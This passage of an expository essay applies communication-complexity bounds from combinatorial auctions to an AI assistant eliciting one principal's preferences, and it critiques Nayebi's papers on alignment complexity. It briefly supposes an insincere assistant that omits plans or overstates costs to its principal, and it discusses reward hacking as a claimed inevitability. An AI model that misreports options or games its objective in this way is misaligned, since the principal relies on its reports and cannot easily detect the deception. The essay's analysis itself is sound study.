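The first is by Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020), in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*. With polynomial communication, a protocol can secure 3/4 of maximum welfare for two XOS bidders if they report sincerely, but a truthful protocol cannot secure more than 3/4 − 1/240, or about 0.746. The proof relies on an idea of Shahar Dobzinski's. In a truthful auction, each bidder in effect chooses from a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' valuations. Dobzinski showed that, with two bidders, any exponential lower bound for one-round protocols also applies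 to truthful protocols with any number of rounds. Assadi and colleagues therefore only had to prove the limit for one-round protocols.

That method cannot show a gap for three XOS bidders, because even protocols that assume sincere bidders can guarantee only about 0.70 of the optimal welfare with three bidders. This is less than the 23/32, or about 0.72, that a one-round protocol guarantees with two.

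Ron and colleagues proved the second result by studying the menus directly, for three bidders who are each either subadditive or single-minded. If bidders are sincere, a protocol with polynomial communication can secure 1/2 of the maximum total value, but a truthful one cannot secure more than 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.366. In the hard case, one bidder wants a particular set of items, and the other two are subadditive and could get a total value of 100 from all the items. The seller must price the set without knowing whether the remaining items are worth anything to the other two bidders.

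| Price of the set | She values it just above the price and buys; the remaining items are worth almost nothing | She values it just below the price and does not buy; the remaining items could have yielded 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 of 100, or 30% | 50 of 130, or 38% |
| 36.6 | 36.6 of 100, or 36.6% | 50 of 136.6, or 36.6% |
| 50 | 50 of 100, or 50% | 50 of 150, or 33% |

The last column uses only 50 because the limit for two subadditive bidders is 1/2. A price of 36.6 gives the best worst-case result. If bidders are sincere, a protocol can avoid the dilemma by asking the single-minded bidder which set she wants and then checking what the other items are worth to the rest. But a truthful protocol needs a menu that prices every set she might want before she names one. Ron and colleagues prove that conveying a menu good enough to beat 0.366 takes exponential communication.

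This gap also holds for more than three bidders, as long as their number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. Qiu and colleagues showed that the gap does not extend to auctions with many more bidders, because the guarantee for sincere bidders then falls to 1/3, below the truthful limit of 0.366.

With many bidders, nobody has proved that requiring truthfulness lowers the guaranteed share for submodular, XOS, subadditive or general valuations. Ron and colleagues report that most researchers expect a large gap, and that fixing a list of allocations in advance is plausibly the best a truthful protocol can do without randomness. But randomized truthful protocols match the sincere guarantee of about 1/√L for general valuations. For submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations, their guaranteed share shrinks only as a power of log log L, and it is not known whether it has to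 shrink at all.

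## What the results imply for an assistant serving one principal

An auctioneer has to weigh the wishes of several bidders, while an assistant that books a holiday or plans a project serves only one person, its *principal*. Zinkevich and colleagues compare the two problems. In their example, Alice asks a software agent to buy her a holiday. The agent has to find out how much a trip to Hawaii is worth to her compared with one to the Bahamas, and whether booking entertainment in advance would add much. It then searches the internet for what is on sale and picks the package whose value to her most exceeds its cost. They warn that if Alice has a general valuation, the agent may need to ask a prohibitive number of questions, just as an auctioneer may.

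The communication bounds for auctions, however, concern several people who each know something the others don't, and Alice has no rival bidders. Whether the bounds apply to her depends on what the agent knows that she doesn't. The three cases below, which neither Zinkevich and colleagues nor Nisan and Segal work out, apply the auction results to this question.

### What each of them knows

Suppose a plan is any selection from L components, such as flights, rooms and tours. With 40 components there are about 1.1 trillion plans.

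If Alice knows which plans are possible, what they cost and which one she likes best, she can name that plan in 40 bits, one per component. The assistant needs no model of her values. This count leaves out the work of finding her favourite among a trillion plans, and she has to give a new instruction if one of the tours is sold out.

If instead the assistant can list every feasible plan, it sends her the list and she picks one. With 20 bits for each price, a list of twenty plans takes 1,200 bits, and her reply takes five. With a million plans, her reply grows only to 20 bits, but the list grows to 60 million. Her work in reading and comparing the plans grows in proportion to their number. An assistant that gets better at finding options therefore makes more work for her unless it discards some of them itself, which it can do safely only if it knows something about her values.

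In the remaining case, only the assistant knows which plans are feasible or what they cost, and there are too many plans to list. Both parties then hold private information, as in a two-bidder auction, and the lower bounds apply.

### When costs can equal values

If every plan costs exactly what it is worth to Alice, every choice gives her a net gain of zero. These costs correspond to the dual valuation in a two-bidder auction, and the same argument applies. Suppose the boat trip's value to her and its cost may each be 2 or 3, and every other plan costs what it is worth to her. If the conversation were the same when the trip's value and cost are both 2 as when they are both 3, it would also be the same in the two cases where they differ. No single choice is right in both of those cases, because the trip is the only wrong choice if it is worth 2 and costs 3, and the only right one if it is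 worth 3 and costs 2. The two cases where value equals cost must therefore lead to different conversations.

Nisan and Segal's result applies to any choice that depends on two parties' valuations, as long as for every valuation the first might have, the second might have one that makes all the alternatives tie. This condition holds if the costs can equal any valuation. Choosing the exact best plan therefore takes at least 2^L − 1 numbers, as it does with two bidders.

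The condition is strong, since costs must be able to vary as irregularly as values. If every component has its own fixed price, the assistant can send Alice 40 prices and she can reply with her favourite plan, although finding it may be hard. Package deals, volume discounts and clashing timetables make the cost of a plan differ from the sum of its components' prices, but they usually follow rules that someone could state briefly.

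### When any acceptable plan will do

A principal might settle for much less than the best plan. In an auction with two bidders, settling for half the maximum value would make the problem easy, because selling everything as one lot guarantees that much. An assistant may have no equally simple plan with a similar guarantee.

Suppose a plan must include exactly half of the components, because smaller plans are useless and larger ones are unaffordable. Alice approves of some half-size plans, and the assistant knows how to arrange some, not necessarily the same ones. A plan is worth 1 if Alice approves of it and the assistant knows how to arrange it, and 0 otherwise. To guarantee any positive share of the maximum, even a millionth, the assistant has to find a plan worth 1 whenever one exists.

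A method that did this would also solve the *set disjointness* problem, in which two people each hold a set of items from the same collection and must find out whether their sets overlap. Once the method has picked a plan, Alice says whether she approves of it and the assistant says whether it is feasible. The sets overlap if and only if both answers are yes.

The bound then follows much as it did for two bidders and half-size bundles. The tied states are replaced by the cases in which the assistant can arrange exactly the plans that Alice rejects, so that the sets never overlap. If two of these cases shared a conversation, the mixed cases would share it too, but the sets overlap in one of the mixed cases. Each case therefore needs its own conversation, which again requires at least one bit for each half-size plan, or 138 billion bits for 40 components. Searching for a plan requires at least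 that many bits, minus those for the two checking answers.

It would not help to know beforehand that an acceptable plan exists. If a short method relied on this knowledge, Alice and the assistant could run it even when no such plan existed, stop it at its normal maximum length, and learn from the checking answers that it had failed. All the difficulty lies in finding the plan, because proving that a particular plan is acceptable takes only 40 bits to name it and two more to confirm it.

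### Which of them has to disclose

Both bounds count messages in either direction. Alice could state her whole valuation and leave the choice to the assistant. Or the assistant could send her the whole table of costs and let her choose, and would then learn only that no other plan is better for her at those costs. So the bounds prove that an enormous amount of information has to pass between them in the worst case, but not that an assistant has to learn its principal's values.

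It hardly matters to a person whether she has to read a trillion prices or state a trillion values, since she can do neither. It would matter if a program spoke for her, as language-model proxies do for bidders, because a program can read a long price list quickly. But someone would first have to get her values into the program.

These counts also assume that the assistant is sincere. If it isn't, Alice and the assistant may have to communicate far more, as Fadel and Segal's manager and selfish expert do. An assistant with aims of its own could leave out a plan or overstate its cost. Alice would find this hard to detect, because here she relies on the assistant for that information.

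### Minimax regret

An assistant with private knowledge of costs can still manage with few questions if a handful of numbers describe the principal's values. Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields (2004), in *Eliciting Bid Taker Non-price Preferences in (Combinatorial) Auctions*, studied a company that buys many items from competing suppliers. Their program holds all the suppliers' bids, so it knows which allocations are possible and what each costs. But the company also cares about matters such as the number of suppliers and their record of delivering on time, and only the company can say how much. In the model, allocation x is worth

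u(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x) − c(x)

where c(x) is its cost, each fᵢ(x) measures one feature and the weight wᵢ is what a unit of that feature is worth in money. Only the weights are unknown.

According to Boutilier and colleagues, buyers often gave loose ranges for these weights but would not commit to exact figures. Instead, they used the software to try out restrictions, such as a limit of five suppliers, and chose by hand among the results. This process did not ensure that they looked at the right trade-offs.

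The *regret* of an allocation, for given weights, is how much better the best alternative would have been. Its *maximum regret* is the largest regret under any weights the buyer has not yet ruled out. The program recommends the allocation with the smallest maximum regret, known as the *minimax regret* choice. In the following made-up example, the buyer says only that she values avoiding each additional supplier at between 1 and 6.

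| Allocation | Suppliers | Price | Price plus trouble at 1 each | Price plus trouble at 6 each | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 100 | 105 | 130 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 104 | 107 | 122 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 115 | 116 | 121 | 11 |

The program recommends B, which can be at most 2 worse than the best choice. It then asks the buyer to compare B with A, the option that could be 2 better. If she prefers B, her figure must be at least 2, and B's maximum regret falls to 1, now relative to C. If she also prefers B to C, her figure is at most 5.5 and B is certainly the best of the three. She doesn't have to work out where between 2 and 5.5 her figure lies.

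A real purchase has too many possible allocations to list in a table. The program therefore finds the allocation with the least regret against a short list of rivals. It then searches for the rival and weights that maximize that allocation's regret, adds the rival to the list and repeats. It stops when the search finds no greater regret than the list already produces. In 100 test problems with 50 items and 500 bids, most took only three or four rounds.

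Boutilier and colleagues modelled their tests on the purchase of transport services. Six weights were unknown, one for the number of winning suppliers in each of five regions and one for the overall number. In one version, a simulated buyer narrowed the range of a weight with a slider, and each move halved the distance between one end of the range and the true weight. In the other, the buyer compared the recommended allocation with the alternative that could beat it by the most. With both methods, average maximum regret fell steeply in the first few steps, and true regret was much lower than the maximum. Many problems quickly reached a maximum regret of zero, though one had not after 100 slider moves.

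These problems were fairly easy from the start. Before the first slider move, the average maximum regret was below 600, while the best allocations were worth 23,960 on average, so even the worst possible weights would have lost about 2.5% of that value. The simulated buyer also never contradicted herself. Stating six weights at ten bits each takes only 60 bits, so the method mainly spares the buyer from having to decide what her weights are.

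### Complexity analyses of AI alignment

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also applies communication complexity to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Its model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, each of which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every one of D possible states of the world. Each agent has some private information about the true state and its own prior probabilities, which may differ from other agents'. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ.

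The main theorems assume that the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, are sincere and hear each other without error. Nayebi chose these generous assumptions so that any difficulty found under them would be at least as great for real people and machines. The table omits constant factors, and ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are.

| Method | Communication |
| --- | --- |
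| Any method | at least M N² log(1/ε) bits for some objectives and priors |
| Methods that end with the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | at least M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Methods that first build a shared prior in a specified way, with each bit changing beliefs only gradually | at least M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Nayebi's own method | at most about M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

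For one principal and one assistant, N is 2. If they must agree to within a thousandth, the first bound is about 40 bits per objective, or 4,000 bits for a hundred objectives, which is little communication. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, as it would if each of the 2^L − 1 possible plans counted as a separate objective. An assistant that only has to choose one plan well rarely needs to agree with its principal on all of them.

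The second bound adds little to the first, because ν is at most 1 while log(1/ε) is about 10. The third can be very large. If 40 yes-or-no facts describe the world, D is about a trillion. But this bound applies only to methods that reconcile the agents' priors in the specified way.

The general bound also has little to do with values as such. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), the first version of the paper, proves it with agents who share a prior and hold private numbers. If two people each know one number and the objective is the average, they need to exchange several digits before their estimates come close, whatever the numbers represent. The factor N² comes from adding a separate bound for every pair of agents. One broadcast message can inform many pairs at once, so this factor looks too high for large groups, but this doesn't matter when N is 2.

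The gap between the general bound and Nayebi's method is wide. For one objective, two agents, a thousand states, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the bound is about 13 bits and the method's guarantee is about 1.3 million messages, again leaving out constants. These results don't establish where the real requirement lies between the two.

Agreement is also a different goal from choosing well. Suppose a hotel room faces either a lively street or a quiet courtyard, and only the assistant knows which. Alice wants either liveliness or quiet, and only she knows which. If all the combinations are equally likely, both put the chance that the room suits her at one half. They agree without communicating, yet one bit from either would settle whether to book it. Nayebi points out that an objective can be whether a particular action is the best one, but Alice and the assistant would also agree that the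 probability that booking is best is one half.

Nayebi then considers agents with limited computing power, who can only draw sample states and score them. The method can be adapted to them, but the upper bound on its running time grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior and very loose standards, the bound is more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This bound applies to one algorithm, so it doesn't show that the task requires so many steps. A separate lower bound covers methods that rely on sampling. If two agents' priors differ by a small amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to detect the difference. For a difference over a hazard that occurs once in a million cases, that is about a million samples.

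Nayebi infers from this that *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the measured objective while defeating its purpose, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and that human oversight should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. The advice is sensible, but the inference goes beyond the theorem. The theorem concerns only the number of samples, and a separate argument would have to show that the system exploits the states nobody sampled. A principal who can talk is also not limited to samples, since she can warn of a rare hazard in one sentence, such as "never book a connection shorter than an hour".

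*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper on training language models with human feedback, claims that no such training can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, resist attacks and changed conditions, and remain practical to compute. It measures difficulty in training samples and computing time, so its result does not directly bear on how much one principal must tell the assistant.

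### Local preferences or a complete model

Nayebi recommends narrowing the objectives, delegating some of them and disclosing values gradually, instead of specifying everything at the start. This is close to what an elicitor does in an auction. The recommendation leaves open whether a capable assistant eventually needs only the preferences that bear on the decision at hand or something close to a complete model of what its principal values.

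Segal's work on budget sets supports the local view. To confirm that a plan is right for her, Alice only has to check that nothing on a suitable menu is better. A smaller menu saves her effort and protects her privacy because she reveals less.

There is a simple argument for the opposite view if the assistant cannot ask follow-up questions. Suppose Alice gives her instructions once, and the assistant must choose the best plan whatever is on offer. If the only offer is a plan at a price of 6, the assistant should decline if the plan is worth 5 to her and accept if it is worth 7. Any plan might be the one on offer, so her instructions must contain her whole valuation, as a bidder's message must in a one-round auction that has to be exactly efficient.

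If the assistant can ask when the offer arrives, its principal can settle the matter with one bit. Someone who answered ten such questions a day for fifty years would answer 182,500, a tiny fraction of the trillion values in a full valuation of 40 components. The assistant needs a complete model of her values only if it must act without further contact, and even a very capable assistant can still ask. But asking becomes harder to arrange as assistants become more capable. An assistant that makes thousands of decisions an hour cannot ask a person about each one, and one that works alone overnight must know enough of her values beforehand to cover whatever might come up.

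A more capable assistant also has new kinds of options to consider. When an assistant that could handle 40 components learns to handle one more, the number of values in a general valuation doubles. The old values constrain the trillion or so new ones only in that adding a component never lowers a plan's value. Alice has to supply 41 new numbers if components affect each other's values only in pairs, and just one if her valuation is additive. How much more the assistant has to learn about Alice as its abilities grow depends mostly on how regular her values are.

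The local view also has a weakness, because someone has to choose which options Alice sees. If the assistant shortlists ten plans out of a million, she cannot correct its low opinion of a plan it never shows her. Nor can she object to a feature it doesn't mention. If her favourite hotel on the list is next to a building site and the assistant doesn't say so, her answer is right only for the hotel as described. So an assistant that relies on local answers still needs a rough idea of her values over a much wider range of plans, at least enough to decide which to show her and which features to mention.

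### How far the analogy holds

The bounds for the assistant come from principals whose values follow no pattern, but people's wishes usually follow one. Zinkevich and colleagues describe travellers whose wishes are intricate but easy to learn. One finds a trip worthwhile only if she can go out on at least three nights, another wants no more than three nights out, and a third wants three or four. If a traveller's values can be written as a formula built from such rules, with each component of the trip appearing only once, the assistant can learn the formula with a polynomial number of value queries. If the formula uses only sum, maximum and an operation that requires every part, and each component has its own price, the assistant can also compute the best purchase in polynomial time.

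An assistant that assumes the wrong structure will miss whatever that structure leaves out. If it assumes that components interact only in pairs, it can ask 820 questions about 40 components and still not learn that three particular ones are intolerable together. Asking about every group of three would take another 9,880 questions. A person who knows about such a problem will often mention it unprompted, but she can't if the assistant only lets her answer value queries.

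Prior knowledge shortens the conversation in a similar way, by reducing the number of valuations Alice might have. In the problem of approved and feasible plans, however, knowing only the probabilities may not be enough. The average-case bound for two independent bidders applies here too, since what Alice approves of may well be independent of what is feasible. For some distributions, though not necessarily realistic ones, an assistant that knew all the probabilities would still need exponentially many bits to get its failure rate below 1%.

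The analogy is weakest where the principal doesn't know her own values. Boutilier and colleagues found that some buyers hadn't settled on weights, partly because the finance director wanted low costs, the marketing staff wanted reliable deliveries and the plant managers wanted few suppliers. Their method can handle some of this. A buyer comparing two allocations may answer "I'm not sure", which the program treats as meaning that they are about equally good, and the buyer's staff can stop negotiating once the maximum regret is small enough.

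The auction theorems exclude, by assumption, a principal who changes her mind when she learns more. In the hotel room example, Alice doesn't know what the room is worth to her until she hears which way it faces, and the assistant doesn't know either until it hears what she likes. Nayebi's framework covers this case, since both parties have partial information about the same state of the world. This may be the usual situation for an assistant that knows more than its principal about what her choices will lead to, and telling her the relevant facts can then be more useful than asking another question about her values.

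A principal who would accept a merely good plan can save the most communication, provided that good plans are reasonably common. Suppose Alice would be happy with any plan she would rank in the top 1% of feasible plans. If the assistant shows her 300 feasible plans drawn at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. She can find the best of the 300 with 299 comparisons. She has to see the same number of plans whether they have 40 components or 400, and the assistant needs no model of her values.

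This is consistent with the bound of 138 billion bits, because that bound comes from hard cases in which there may be only one acceptable plan among billions, so that almost all of the top 1% of feasible plans would be worthless. An assistant can sometimes tell from her reactions whether good plans are common. If she likes several of the first 300, they evidently are. If she rejects them all, the assistant knows only that acceptable plans are probably rare, and it has to ask her what was wrong with the ones she saw.
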